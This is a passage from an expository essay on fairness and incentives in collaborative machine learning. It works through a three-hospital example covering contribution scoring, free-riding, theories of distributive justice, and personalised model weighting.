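An ordinary test assumes there is no difference, so a group with little data will nearly always pass. *Fair yet Asymptotically Equal Collaborative Learning* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2023) had a similar problem in testing whether contribution scores had stopped changing. Because the hoped-for result was no change, the paper set the false-alarm rate at 0.5 instead of 0.05, which makes the test much more likely to detect a change. For two hospitals with 20 measurements each, a test at this rate would detect a true difference of 1 day about two thirds of the time, but it would also report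 a difference half the time when there was none.

An equivalence test reverses the usual burden of proof, so the hospitals must show that their datasets are similar. They first agree on the largest difference they would tolerate, say 1 day. They calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference between their averages, and call the datasets equivalent only if the whole interval lies between −1 and 1 day. With 20 measurements each, the interval extends 1.6 days on either side of the observed difference, so they couldn't pass even if their averages were identical. They would need about 170 measurements each for an 80% chance of passing when there is no true difference.

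If the hospitals can't collect that many measurements, they have to rely more on the questionnaire. Two hospitals that use the same protocol and equipment and draw patients from the same city have good reason to expect similar data, and 20 measurements wouldn't add much evidence.

### Scores that differ between equivalent participants

Contribution scores are a poor substitute for these checks because participants with equivalent data often get different scores. Calculating exact Shapley values requires training a model for every possible subgroup of participants, so most schemes approximate them by recombining the updates from each round and testing how well partial groups would have done. Both the training and the approximation involve chance, which can make the scores differ.

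Lin and colleagues gave ten participants 600 randomly chosen images of handwritten digits each, so their true contributions were about equal. In each round, the server picked two of them with a probability proportional to their current scores. Only those two received the latest model, trained it and got new scores. The scores drifted apart, and a small early gap between two participants kept growing. The participants' final models also differed in accuracy. This design creates a feedback loop, because a lucky early score gives a participant more chances to be picked. Lin and colleagues included it as a warning. Their own method scores everyone until the scores settle, and only then gives out rewards.

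Scores can also differ without a feedback loop. Pejo (2026), in *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, found that scores for 20 participants with i.i.d. data formed bell curves around zero, so some participants had negative scores for data as good as everyone else's. In Pejo and colleagues' experiments, four honest participants with equivalent data had average Shapley-type scores of 0.198, 0.198, 0.191 and 0.222. Each score varied by 0.04 to 0.06 between repeats, so these gaps don't show a real difference between the participants.

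Geimer, Fiz and State did the largest study of this, with more than 20,000 training runs on four image datasets and three or five participants. They compared eight aggregation rules, which are methods the server uses to combine updates. They took each participant's share of the data as its true contribution, which is reasonable when the data are of the same kind and nearly equal in size.

When the datasets were nearly equal in size, equal shares were closer to the true shares than any measured score was. The average squared error of equal shares was 0.0022 with three participants and 0.0016 with five, while the best score in any of the experiments had an error of 0.005. With federated averaging and three participants, the least accurate score was typically 6 to 7 percentage points away from the participant's true share. When the sizes were very unequal, most scores were more accurate than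 equal shares.

Switching the aggregation rule could also change one participant's payment by 30% of the total reward, and in some cases by 50%, even though the data were the same. The participants would then have a reason to argue about which rule to use.

*FEDRANDOM* (Geimer, Fiz Pontiveros and State, 2026), by the same researchers, suggests two ways to do this. The simpler one is to train with each of the eight rules and average the scores. The other, FedRandom, picks one of five rules at random in every round, repeats the whole training 30 times and averages the results. FedRandom's scores varied at most a quarter as much as those from the eight separate rules. Part of the improvement may come from leaving out Krum, which gave by far the most erratic scores in the earlier study.

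Stable scores can still be wrong. On near-equal splits of one image set, FedRandom's average distance from the size-based truth was 0.342, compared with 0.349 for the simpler method. By the formula in the 2024 study, equal shares would be within about 0.05 of that truth on average. Averaging removes random errors but not errors that recur in every run, and 30 extra training runs take a lot of computation.

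Participants can also raise their scores on purpose. *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) considers schemes that retrain the model on different combinations of data. A participant can cheat by using better data in combinations where its own data make up an unusually large part, and worse data where they make up a small part. This increased Shapley values by up to 210%. Zheng and colleagues propose a variant, Truth-Shapley, under which honest reporting is the best strategy. Pejo also cites work showing that participants can gain by splitting their data and posing as several parties.

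### When to treat two scores as equal

A practical rule is to treat two scores as equal if they differ by less than their run-to-run spread. To measure the spread, the group trains several times with different random starting points, preferably with more than one aggregation rule, and records every participant's score each time. In Pejo and colleagues' experiment, the largest gap between honest participants was 0.031 and the spread was at least 0.038, so all four should get the same reward. The cosine scores for clean and fully random labels differed by 0.042 with a spread of 0.001, so that difference is real.

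Repeated training shows only how much the scores vary because of randomness in training. Every run uses the same records, so it doesn't show how much they depend on which patients each hospital happened to see. In the running example, averaging the same 60 measurements gives the same result every time. The hospitals should therefore also draw random samples from their own records, with repeats allowed, and recalculate the scores for each sample. This gives a better idea of how much the scores could have differed by chance.

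A small gap also doesn't prove that the data are equally good, because the score may be too noisy to show a difference. In the experiment with random labels, the participant whose labels were all random had a Shapley-type score of 0.189, and the one with clean labels had 0.203. The spread was about 0.03, so the rule would give them equal rewards. The cosine scores revealed the problem, and a table of every model tested at every site would too.

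## Same kind of data, different amounts

Suppose the three hospitals still treat the same kind of patient, but A has 10 measurements, B has 20 and C has 30. The total is still 60, so the shared average is exactly as accurate as it was when each hospital had 20.

| Hospital | Measurements | Error alone | Error with shared model | Gain | Gain per measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1.0 | 0.167 | 0.833 | 0.083 |
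| B | 20 | 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.333 | 0.017 |
| C | 30 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.006 |

Hospital C supplies half the data but gets an eighth of the total gain, while A supplies a sixth of the data and gets five eighths. All three hospitals end with the same error, so the one that starts with the highest error gains the most.

C still does better inside the group than outside it. Its error would be 0.2 if it worked only with B and 0.25 if only with A. Any smaller group has fewer than 60 measurements and is worse for all its members, so nobody gains by leaving. By Donahue and Kleinberg's definitions, the arrangement is perfectly egalitarian and far from proportional. Exact proportionality would give A three times C's error, or 0.5, which is three times A's actual error.

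### What counts as a contribution

When the hospitals had 20 measurements each, the Shapley value gave them equal shares whether v measured the accuracy of a group's model or its members' total improvement over working alone. When they have 10, 20 and 30 measurements, which hospital contributed most depends on which of these v measures.

| Group | Measurements | Accuracy: 2 − 10/N | Improvement over working alone |
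|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 20 | 1.5 | 0 |
| C | 30 | 1.667 | 0 |
| A and B | 30 | 1.667 | 0.833 |
| A and C | 40 | 1.75 | 0.833 |
| B and C | 50 | 1.8 | 0.433 |
| All three | 60 | 1.833 | 1.333 |

Averaging each hospital's additions over the six possible joining orders gives these Shapley values:

| Value measured as | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.386 | 0.661 | 0.786 |
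| Improvement | 0.578 | 0.378 | 0.378 |

With accuracy, C comes first and A last. With improvement, A comes first.

When A joins B and C, the accuracy of the group's model rises only from 1.8 to 1.833, because ten more measurements hardly matter to an average that already rests on 50. The group's total improvement rises by 0.9, from 0.433 to 1.333. A's own improvement accounts for 0.833 of that, and B and C gain 0.033 each. So when value means improvement, most of what A "contributes" is the benefit that A receives, and a hospital can get a high score because its own model was poor before it joined.

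If the question is how to divide the surplus from working together, A should rank first, because most of that surplus exists only when A takes part. A would still owe the other two money in a settlement, because it already gains 0.833 from using the model, which is 0.256 more than its Shapley value. B and C tie only because of these particular dataset sizes. If C had 40 measurements, its share would be about 0.008 larger than B's.

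Alkarmi and colleagues use another value function, which adds up the payoffs of all participants, including those outside the group whose data they are valuing. In the example, this triples the accuracy value, so the shares are 1.158, 1.983 and 2.358, and C's is again the largest.

Even when everyone agrees to measure accuracy, C's share is only about twice A's, although C has three times the data. If each joined first, C would add 1.667 and A would add 1. If each joined last, C would add 0.167 and A 0.033, a ratio of five to one. The Shapley value averages over all positions, and the early ones add most to the average because the first measurements reduce the error most. Crediting each hospital only with what the others would lose without it would therefore favour C far more than the Shapley value does.

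### Shares in proportion

Choosing a value function means deciding what the hospitals should be rewarded for, which is an ethical question. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle argues that a distribution between two people is just when their shares are in the same ratio as the people themselves. He says quarrels start when equals get unequal shares or unequals get equal ones. He also says that partners dividing a common fund should take out shares in proportion to what they put in.

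Under this rule, three hospitals with 20 measurements each should get equal shares, and hospitals with 10, 20 and 30 measurements should get shares in the ratio 1:2:3. In both cases, each hospital's share is proportional to its number of measurements.

It is less clear what the ratio should apply to. Dividing the total gain of 1.333 in the ratio 1 to 2 to 3 would give A 0.222, B 0.444 and C 0.667. But C's error when working alone is 0.333, so even a perfect estimate could not give C a gain larger than that. Aristotle's example avoids this problem because partners can split money however they like.

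Applying the ratio to errors gives errors of 0.5 for A, 0.25 for B and 0.167 for C. Each hospital's error is half what it would be alone, which sounds fair, though A still gains three times as much as C in absolute terms. But the group would have to give A and B worse models than it could, which would reduce the total gain from 1.333 to 0.917.

Aristotle also notices that people who agree on dividing shares in proportion to merit still disagree about what merit is. Supporters of democracy base it on free birth, supporters of oligarchy on wealth, and supporters of aristocracy on virtue. For the hospitals, merit could be the number of measurements they contribute, the effort behind them, or keeping their side of the agreement. In the last case, hospitals that kept the agreement would get equal shares.

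### Advantages that nobody earned

If C has more data because it serves a large city and A serves a valley, C did nothing to deserve its larger dataset. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) argues that nobody deserves a more favourable starting place in society. His difference principle allows the better placed to gain from their good fortune only on terms that also improve the situation of the worse off.

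When the data already exist, the principle favours giving everyone the shared model, because giving A a worse one would not help A. But the principle would allow an inequality that left A better off. Suppose C would collect 60 measurements instead of 30 if its model were somewhat better than A's. The group would then have 90 measurements. If A got a model based on 72 of them, its error would be 0.139, which is less than the 0.167 that A gets under strict equality.

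Rawls meant the difference principle for the basic structure of society. Once that structure is just, he let other inequalities arise from people's voluntary arrangements. A hospital consortium is a voluntary arrangement, so applying the principle to it is an analogy. The analogy is closer where hospital funding is unjust, because Rawls's condition for leaving voluntary arrangements alone is then not met.

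The result also depends on comparing what the hospitals end up with. If "worst off" meant the hospital that gained least from the collaboration, the same reasoning would favour compensating C, the largest hospital. Rawls compares people's overall situations, not their gains from a particular project.

Rawls distinguishes the difference principle from a principle of redress, which requires compensation for undeserved inequalities. Donahue and Kleinberg lean towards redress in suggesting that a hospital short of resources because of past discrimination might deserve a lower error than its richer partner. When hospitals have the same kind of data, a single model has the same expected error at each of them. The only way to use the model to give A a lower error than C is therefore to raise C's error, and it would be more useful to help A collect data.

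### Luck, choice and effort

Donahue and Kleinberg describe two small hospitals, one poor and one that made less effort. An argument from undeserved advantage can't settle every case, because the second hospital chose how much effort to make.

Luck egalitarians, the best known of whom are the philosophers Ronald Dworkin and G. A. Cohen, build this difference into their theory. *Brute Luck Equality and Desert* defines brute luck as luck in outcomes that a person could not have deliberately influenced earlier, such as genes or an unforeseeable lightning strike, and option luck as luck in outcomes the person could have influenced, such as the result of buying a lottery ticket. Luck egalitarians' central claim is that justice should neutralise differences due to brute luck. On this view, a poor hospital's shortage of data is brute luck, so it should get the full model, while a hospital that skipped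 the work can fairly be asked to bear some of the consequences.

Dworkin holds people responsible for their ambitions and tastes but not for their resources. Cohen objects that people don't always choose their tastes, and holds them responsible for their choices but not for their luck. If a hospital has a small dataset because its board cares little about research, the hospital would be responsible for that on Dworkin's view. On Cohen's view, its responsibility would depend on whether the board could have cared more.

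People who believe in desert think that rewards should go to those who have earned them. Whether that favours C depends on what earns the reward. Suppose a hospital with A's staff and budget would normally collect 15 measurements and one with C's would collect 45. A and C have each collected two thirds of the normal amount. They deserve the same if desert depends on effort, but C deserves three times as much if it depends on output. *Brute Luck Equality and Desert* argues that any plausible theory of desert is compatible with neutralising brute luck. If that is right, people who believe in desert and people who want to neutralise brute luck agree about both of Donahue and Kleinberg's hospitals, and a real group would still have to find out which kind of hospital it is dealing with.

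It is hard to tell whether a hospital contributed less data by choice or because of constraints. Donahue and Kleinberg's example of effort is a hospital that spent a larger share of its annual budget on data than a comparable partner. Budget share is a sensible measure when two hospitals have similar resources, but it works badly when they don't, because a poor hospital may have to close a clinic to spend 1% on data. A hospital also has a reason to describe its choices as constraints.

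Better accounting may not solve the problem, since effort can depend on circumstance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice and Bad Luck* raises the possibility that a person's level of effort is inseparable from their level of talent. Similarly, a hospital that already has a research nurse and a working database gets more data from an hour of staff time, so it has more reason to put in the hour, and its extra effort is partly a result of those resources.

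When the data already exist, treating a lazy hospital as poor gives it a model it didn't earn but leaves the others' models as accurate as before. Treating a poor hospital as lazy, and so reducing its model to the proportional level, raises its error from 0.167 to 0.5. A group that can't tell whether a hospital is lazy or poor should therefore lean towards the shared model.

The same encyclopedia entry describes the objection of relational egalitarians, who would say that justice is about whether people stand in equal relations to one another, and that focusing on luck misses the point. For hospitals, this would mean asking whether A has a real say in the rules or has to accept whatever C proposes.

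### Reasons from desert and reasons from incentives

C can claim a larger share on grounds of desert, for what it has already done, or on the separate ground of incentive, because of what it will do if it gets nothing extra, such as leaving the group or collecting less data.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020) give both reasons in *Hierarchically Fair Federated Learning*. They agree with Xu and Lyu that equal rewards are unfair to whoever spent most on data, and add that strong participants may quit or form a group without the weak ones. The two reasons lead to similar conclusions, but how strong each one is depends on the case. If C's 30 measurements were a by-product of its billing system, it made no special effort and would have collected them anyway, so neither reason is strong. If A spent a year finding 10 patients with a rare condition, it strongly deserves a bigger reward, but that reward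 might bring in only one or two more patients. If the project is finished and the hospitals will never work together again, desert is the only remaining reason for a bigger reward.

The threat to form a group without the weaker members is not very convincing when data are of the same kind, because the remaining members would lose accuracy. If B and C excluded A, their error would be 0.2 instead of 0.167.

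They might still leave if the hospitals are rivals. C's error is 0.667 lower than A's when each trains alone, and this lead disappears with the shared model. A commercial lab could easily care more about keeping its lead than about lowering its own error by 0.167. So the argument from exit needs an assumption that we can't get from the accuracy figures, either about competition or about the cost of having another member. The argument is weak where hospitals don't compete for patients.

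### The patients

The claims considered so far all belong to institutions. Taik and colleagues object that giving weaker models to low contributors ignores structural barriers to contributing, and that in medicine and finance "it is the patient or customer who pays the price."

In the example, if A's model is reduced to the proportional level, its estimate of recovery time is typically off by about 0.7 days instead of 0.4. The larger error falls on A's patients, who had no part in deciding how much data A collected. This matters most for the lazy hospital. Even if its managers deserve a penalty, its patients don't, so the argument from desert supports penalizing the institution, for example with a fee or the loss of a vote in the consortium, rather than giving it a worse model.

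Taik and colleagues also think that dealing with free-riders, who use the shared model without contributing, is more about protecting a system from abuse than about fairness. That is convincing when a participant sends fake updates, but less so when an honest hospital sees how much data the others have and reasonably decides to collect less, which is the case economists worry about.

### How much hospitals collect when everyone gets the model

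Suppose the hospitals have no data yet, and each decides how much to collect after the group promises everyone the shared model. *Mechanism Design for Collaborative Normal Mean Estimation* (Chen, Zhu and Kandasamy, 2023) analyses this situation for an average like the one in the example. Each party wants to minimise its loss, which is its squared error plus a fixed cost for every measurement it takes. Let the cost be 0.001 per measurement, in the same units as the squared error.

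A hospital working alone with n measurements has a loss of 10/n + 0.001 · n, where the first term is its error and the second is the cost of collecting the data. One more measurement lowers the error by about 10/n² and adds 0.001 to the cost. These amounts are equal at n = 100, so the hospital collects 100 measurements, and its loss is 0.1 from error plus 0.1 from cost.

In a group of three with equal access, a hospital's loss is 10/N + 0.001 · n, where N is the number of measurements the group has collected and n is the number the hospital collected itself. One more measurement lowers the hospital's error by 10/N² but adds 0.001 for collecting it, so the hospital stops when N reaches 100, whoever collected the data.

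But each measurement lowers the error of all three hospitals, so the group should keep measuring until 3 · 10/N² equals 0.001, at N = 173.

| | Total measurements | Each hospital's error | Each hospital's cost | Each hospital's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each works alone | 300 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Everyone gets the model | 100 | 0.1 | 0.033 | 0.133 |
| Best for the group | 173 | 0.058 | 0.058 | 0.115 |

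The costs in the bottom two rows assume that the hospitals split the work equally. The hospitals would not keep a promise to collect 58 each without some way to enforce it. If B and C collect 58 each, A has a loss of 0.087 if it collects nothing, compared with 0.115 if it keeps its promise. B and C have the same incentive.

With equal access, each hospital's error is the same as if it worked alone. The hospitals benefit only by spending less, and their patients get no better estimates. This matters to anyone who supports equal shares for the patients' sake.

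Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan (2022), in *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning*, prove a similar result for a general accuracy curve and for parties with different costs. Only the party with the lowest cost collects anything, and it collects what it would have collected alone. They call this "catastrophic free-riding". It happens even when the costs differ only slightly. If a measurement costs A 0.001 and costs the others 0.0011, B and C would each want about 95 measurements alone. A's 100 are already more than that, so they collect none. A has a loss of 0.2, the same as without the group, while B and C each have a loss of 0.1.

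Their example is a government that orders makers of self-driving cars to share their driving data. In the model, the law has no effect on accuracy, because the companies cut back until each uses about as much data as before.

Collaboration can also fail completely. In the running example, a hospital with no data guesses and has an error of 2. If a measurement costs about 0.15, a hospital collecting data alone does best with 8 measurements, for a loss of 2.45, so it prefers to guess. Three hospitals that shared the cost of 14 measurements would each have a loss of 1.41. Yet if everyone gets the model and one hospital's cost is slightly lower than the others', that hospital would have to collect everything by itself, so no data is collected. Karimireddy and colleagues conclude that a problem too expensive for one party stays unsolved. If the costs are exactly equal, however, the hospitals can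 also settle on splitting 8 measurements, since none of them would then gain by stopping.

"Catastrophic" describes the effect on accuracy better than the effect on the hospitals' total loss. With three hospitals, equal access achieves 79% of the loss reduction that perfect coordination could achieve. This share falls to 66% with ten hospitals and 55% with a hundred. These results assume that parties care only about their own error and costs. Karimireddy and colleagues mention that data sharing is already common in genomics research, so the prediction doesn't fit every field.

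Free-riding is another possible explanation for A's 10 measurements. If each measurement costs 0.00278, the hospitals in an equal-access group stop collecting once they have 60 in total. They could divide the 60 as 10, 20 and 30, and none of them would then want to collect more or less. A could have the same budget and diligence as C but have collected less because, under equal access, C's data made further measurements not worth their cost to A.

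### Data that exist and data still to collect

Karimireddy and colleagues accept that free access to data does the most good once the data exist, if privacy is not a concern, but they object to promising free access beforehand. A fair way to share 60 existing measurements can be a bad rule to announce to hospitals that have not started collecting.

For existing data, the difference principle favours giving everyone the shared model. But as a rule for the future, unconditional access leaves every hospital with a loss of 0.133, when 0.115 is possible. The same principle would then favour whatever rule gets the worst-placed hospital closest to 0.115.

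Such a rule doesn't have to give anyone a worse model in practice. Chen and colleagues describe one in which a party gets the others' data only if it submits its part of the group's best total. Here that part is 58 measurements. A hospital that meets this quota has a loss of 0.115, and one that refuses works alone and has a loss of 0.2, so all three meet it. They all get the same model, with an error of 0.058. Payments can also restore the incentive to contribute, but they aren't needed here.

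The hospitals have to believe that the quota will be enforced. If A turns up with 40 measurements, everyone would be better off letting it in, and if A expects this, it has little reason to meet the quota. The group therefore needs a contract or a server that applies the rule automatically. Karimireddy and colleagues assume a server that always does what it announced, and point out that self-interested parties would then never trigger the penalty. A hospital that falls short by accident, or because it can't afford the quota, would still trigger it.

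A uniform quota is hard on the poor hospital. If a measurement costs A five times as much as the others, its 58 measurements cost it 0.29 instead of 0.058. It would still join, since its loss alone would be 0.45, but it spends five times as much for the same model. If its costs were more than about ten times the others', it would leave. The group could instead ask each hospital to spend the same amount, so that A owes about 12 measurements. B and C would have good reason to accept this, because their error is about 0.079 with A's 12 measurements and 0.087 without A. This is close to what a luck egalitarian would recommend, since A makes an equal effort and is not penalised for its high costs. But someone has to check the costs, because a hospital gains by exaggerating them.

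A quota also works only if the measurements are real. A hospital could collect nothing, make up 58 numbers, and afterwards remove its invented average from the shared one, since it knows that average and its weight. Its own error would be 0.087, and the other hospitals would be using a contaminated estimate. Checking whether the numbers look plausible doesn't help much because, as Chen and colleagues point out, a party can take a few real measurements and generate the rest to match them. Their mechanism compares each party's submission with the others' data, and the more it differs, the more noise the mechanism adds to what that party receives. This keeps the total loss within twice the best possible. Bornstein, Bedi and colleagues (2024) likewise argue in *FACT or Fiction* that earlier schemes against free-riding did not deal with participants who lie to the server.

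Making up for fabricated data involves a different kind of justice from dividing shares. Aristotle separates correcting a wrong from distributing goods. To correct a wrong, the judge considers only the damage and treats the parties as equals, so a small hospital that fakes its data owes the others as much as a large one that did the same damage.

Rules that aim only to get more data can also be far from what anyone deserves. Karimireddy and colleagues derive the rule that brings in the most data when costs are known. It improves a party's model by just enough to cover the cost of each additional measurement. Every party is exactly as well off as it would be alone, and the entire benefit of collaboration goes into a more accurate model for the people who use it. A party with lower collection costs has to collect more before it gets anything from the others, and then gets a smaller improvement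 for each additional measurement. This is unfair by Aristotle's standard, under which partners take out in proportion to what they put in, though the patients in Taik and colleagues' paper might be happy with it.

Hospitals usually have patient records already, because doctors needed them for treatment, but someone has to clean and label the records, and a lawyer has to approve their use. Karimireddy and colleagues allow the cost of a data point to include the privacy risk of revealing it. So a promise of equal access may not change how many patients a hospital measures, but it can change how many records it prepares for the joint training. If the group plans to train a second model next year, how it treats A's 10 measurements now will also affect how many records each hospital prepares then.

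## What one shared model does when the data differ in kind

So far the hospitals have all treated the same kind of patient, so their true averages were identical and σ² was zero. If the patients or surgical teams differ, a procedure might shorten recovery by four days at one hospital, five at another and three at the third, and no single number would be right for all three.

Donahue and Kleinberg designed their model for this situation. Each hospital's true average is drawn at random from a distribution with variance σ², so when σ² = 1 it typically lies about one day from the common average. Each hospital knows how many measurements it has but not how unusual its patients are, and it wants the lowest expected error on its own patients.

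### The error of the shared average

In a group with N measurements in total, the expected error of the shared average at hospital j is

error = μe / N + σ² · [(N − n_j)² + Σ n_i²] / N²,

where the sum runs over the other hospitals in the group.

The part μe / N comes from the variation between measurements. It is the same 10 / N as before, so it falls with every measurement that anyone adds. The part with σ² comes from the differences between hospitals. Hospital j has weight n_j / N in the shared average, so the average leaves out (N − n_j) / N of whatever sets its patients apart, which gives (N − n_j)² / N² when squared. The average also includes what sets each other hospital i apart, with weight n_i / N, which adds n_i² / N².

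When A, B and C have 20 measurements each and σ² = 1, variation between measurements adds 10/60, or 0.167, to each hospital's error. The shared model gives each hospital's own data only a third of the weight, so the missing two thirds add (2/3)² = 0.444, and the two other hospitals add 1/9 each, or 0.222 together. The total is 0.833, compared with 0.5 for a hospital working alone. Sharing therefore raises every hospital's error by 0.333, the same amount by which it lowered the error when σ² was zero.

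The shares are still equal. All three hospitals have the same model, the same expected error and the same loss from taking part. Because they hold equal amounts of data, their errors are also exactly proportional. Every hospital would do better to leave the arrangement, even though it fully satisfies both definitions of fairness.

### The break-even point

For M hospitals with n measurements each, the formula simplifies to

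error = μe / (M · n) + σ² · (M − 1) / M.

Subtracting μe / n, the error of working alone, leaves

(M − 1) / M · (σ² − μe / n).

Sharing helps only when n, the number of measurements per hospital, is less than μe/σ². With μe = 10 and σ² = 1, the break-even point is 10 measurements per hospital. The number of hospitals affects how much each one gains or loses, but not whether it gains or loses.

| Hospitals in the group | Error with 5 measurements each | With 10 each | With 20 each |
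|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (working alone) | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1.333 | 1 | 0.833 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.95 |

All three columns approach 1 as the group grows. A very large group can estimate the common average almost exactly, but each hospital's own average still differs from it, with an expected squared distance of σ² = 1. A hospital that works alone with n measurements has an error of 10/n, so once it has more than ten measurements, its own rough estimate is better than the large group's precise estimate of the common average.

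Sharing a model can therefore stop helping a group as its members collect more data. Three hospitals with 5 measurements each lower their errors from 2 to 1.333 by sharing, but once each has 20, they would do better training alone. Donahue and Kleinberg prove that, for hospitals of equal size, the only stable arrangement below the break-even point is a single group of all the hospitals, while above it each must train alone for the arrangement to be stable.

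The hospitals would usually not notice that their averages differed too much for sharing to help. If two hospitals with 20 measurements each have true averages d days apart, the shared average has an expected error of 0.25 + d²/4, so sharing helps only if d is less than 1. The usual test for comparing two averages detects a one-day difference only 17% of the time. More data doesn't solve this, because the break-even difference shrinks as fast as the test's standard error. With 80 measurements each, sharing stops helping at half a day, and the test still detects a difference of that size only 17% of the time.

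If σ² = 1, the test detects a difference between a given pair of hospitals with 20 measurements about 26% of the time, and a single test of all three averages detects one about 37% of the time. Most groups that ran these tests would find no difference, share, and end up with an expected error two thirds higher than before. An equivalence test with the earlier tolerance of 1 day protects them better, since 1 day is exactly the break-even difference for two hospitals with 20 measurements.

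### Different amounts of different data

When sizes differ as well, the hospital with more data pulls the shared average towards its own patients. Donahue and Kleinberg work through a hospital with 6 measurements that shares with a larger one, again with μe = 10 and σ² = 1:

| Measurements | Small hospital alone | Small hospital, shared | Large hospital alone | Large hospital, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
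| 6 and 20 | 1.67 | 1.57 | 0.5 | 0.491 |
| 6 and 30 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 6 and 40 | 1.67 | 1.73 | 0.25 | 0.251 |

Both hospitals gain when the larger one has 20 measurements, neither gains when it has 30, and both lose when it has 40. With 40, the small hospital loses even though its partner has more data, because the partner has 87% of the weight and the shared estimate mostly reflects the partner's patients. The large hospital loses because the small hospital's 6 measurements are too few to make up for coming from different patients.

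The two always gain or lose together, which follows from the error formula. Writing out the condition for the small hospital to gain and simplifying gives

2 · n_s · n_l / (n_s + n_l) < μe / σ²,

where n_s and n_l are the two hospitals' numbers of measurements. The condition for the large hospital is identical. The left side is the harmonic mean of the two sizes, which is 9.2, 10 and 10.4 in the three rows. It is always less than twice the smaller size, so a hospital with 5 measurements or fewer gains from any single partner, however large, and so does the partner.

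In groups of three or more, some can gain while others lose. Suppose two hospitals have 5 measurements each and a third has 25. Sharing among all three lowers the small hospitals' errors from 2 to 1.55 but raises the large one's from 0.4 to 0.41. The two small hospitals would do better as a pair, with an error of 1.5 each. The large one would prefer to share with just one of them, which would lower its error to 0.39. But that small hospital's error would then be 1.72, so it would rather pair with the other small one. Donahue and Kleinberg find that the only stable arrangement is for the two small hospitals to share and the large one to work alone. When the data were of the same kind, a group that left out a member always lost accuracy, but here all three hospitals have lower errors after the split than when they all share.

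### How far apart the errors can be

With data of the same kind, the shared model had the same expected error at every hospital. With σ² = 1, the small hospital's error in the 6-and-20 pair is 3.19 times the large one's, even though both use the same estimate. The pair therefore meets egalitarian fairness only if λ, the largest ratio allowed between two errors, is at least 3.19.

Donahue and Kleinberg prove a limit on this ratio. If the largest party has at most c · μe/σ² measurements, meaning c times the break-even number, then no party's error is more than 2c + 1 times another's. The proof narrows the possibilities down to the worst case:

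1. In any group that uses the shared average, a party with more data has a lower error than one with less, because the average gives it more weight.
2. Adding another party to the group reduces the ratio between two given members' errors, so the ratio is largest when those two are on their own.
3. In a pair, the ratio rises when the large party gets more data and falls when the small one does. The worst case is therefore a tiny party next to one of the largest size allowed.
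4. The shared average is then almost entirely the large party's own. Its error is about μe/n_l, while the small party's is about μe/n_l + 2σ², since both parties' true averages deviate from the common one.
5. If n_l = c · μe/σ², then μe/n_l = σ²/c, and the ratio is (σ²/c + 2σ²) / (σ²/c) = 2c + 1.

No smaller bound would always hold. A hospital with 20 measurements has c = 2, so the bound is 5. When it is paired with a hospital that has one measurement, the actual ratio is 4.76.

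The limit depends on the size of the largest hospital but not on the smallest. If two hospitals have 1 and 1,000 measurements, the ratio of their errors is 1,000 to 1 when they work alone and at most 201 to 1 when they share. As σ² approaches zero, so does c, and the limit approaches 1, meaning equal errors, as when the data are of the same kind. But both hospitals can do worse by sharing even when the ratio is below its limit. With 6 and 40 measurements, the ratio is 6.89 and the limit is 9, yet both hospitals do worse than they would alone.

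### Errors compared with contributions

Proportional fairness compares errors with amounts of data. Donahue and Kleinberg call a group α-proportional if, for every pair of members,

small party's error ≤ α · (n_l / n_s) · large party's error.

If the condition holds at α = 1, the small party's error is at most what exact proportionality would give it. If it holds only for a larger α, the small party does worse than its contribution would justify.

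When a hospital works alone, its error multiplied by its number of measurements is always 10, so it gains from sharing if this product falls below 10. The smallest α that works for the pair is the small hospital's product divided by the large one's.

| Measurements | Small hospital's product | Large hospital's product | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 20 | 9.41 | 9.82 | 0.96 |
| 6 and 30 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
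| 6 and 40 | 10.38 | 10.06 | 1.03 |

Only the last pair treats the small hospital worse than proportionally, and both of its members would rather leave. Donahue and Kleinberg prove that α is at most 1 in any individually rational group, meaning one where nobody does worse than alone. The proof calculates how much data the large party must have for α to exceed 1. With that much data, the large party would have a lower error by itself.

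Exact proportionality is therefore the worst result for a small party in a voluntary group that uses the shared average. A large participant that demands it is asking that the small one's percentage improvement be no greater than its own. The theorem's converse is false. In the group with 5, 5 and 25 measurements, the products are 7.8, 7.8 and 10.2, so the small hospitals do better than proportionality and the large one still loses.

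Accuracy losses from collaboration also undermine the correlation that Xu and Lyu use to score fairness. If three participants have accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% alone and 50%, 60% and 70% together, the correlation is 1 although each has lost ten percentage points. Tastan, Horváth and Nandakumar (2025), in *CYCle*, criticise the measure for ignoring negative gains. They propose aiming for a high average gain from collaboration and a small spread in gains across participants. The spread alone would also miss the losses in this example, since it is zero when everyone loses ten points.

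### A different average for each hospital

Besides using the shared average or working alone, each hospital could combine the three averages with its own set of weights, an approach Donahue and Kleinberg call fine-grained federation. Hospital A would put most weight on its own average and a little on the others, and B and C would do the same with theirs.

With equal sizes, the best weights amount to mixing the hospital's own average with the shared one, where its own average gets the fraction

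σ² / (σ² + μe / n).

The fraction is zero when σ² is zero, so every hospital uses the shared average, and it approaches 1 as σ² grows, so each hospital relies almost entirely on its own data. For 20 measurements and σ² = 1, it is 1/1.5, or two thirds. The hospital's own average also makes up a third of the shared one, so its total weight is 2/3 + 1/9, or about 0.778, and the other two hospitals' averages each get about 0.111.

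The personalised version then has an expected error of 0.389 for every hospital, of which 0.315 comes from variation between measurements and 0.074 from differences between hospitals. This is lower than the error of the shared average (0.833) or of working alone (0.5).

If the hospitals' own averages are 4.1, 5.0 and 4.7, as in the earlier example, their personalised estimates are 4.27, 4.87 and 4.67. The three models differ, but they follow the same rule and give each hospital the same expected error, the same gain and the same gain per measurement. Identical models could also give the hospitals equal errors, but the errors would be higher, at 0.833. When the data differ in kind, hospitals can therefore be treated equally without having the same model, and requiring the same model can make all of them worse off.

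Personalised weights also rescue the pairs that the shared average harmed:

| Measurements | Small hospital: alone, shared, personalised | Large hospital: alone, shared, personalised |
|---|---|---|
| 6 and 20 | 1.67, 1.57, 1.00 | 0.5, 0.491, 0.44 |
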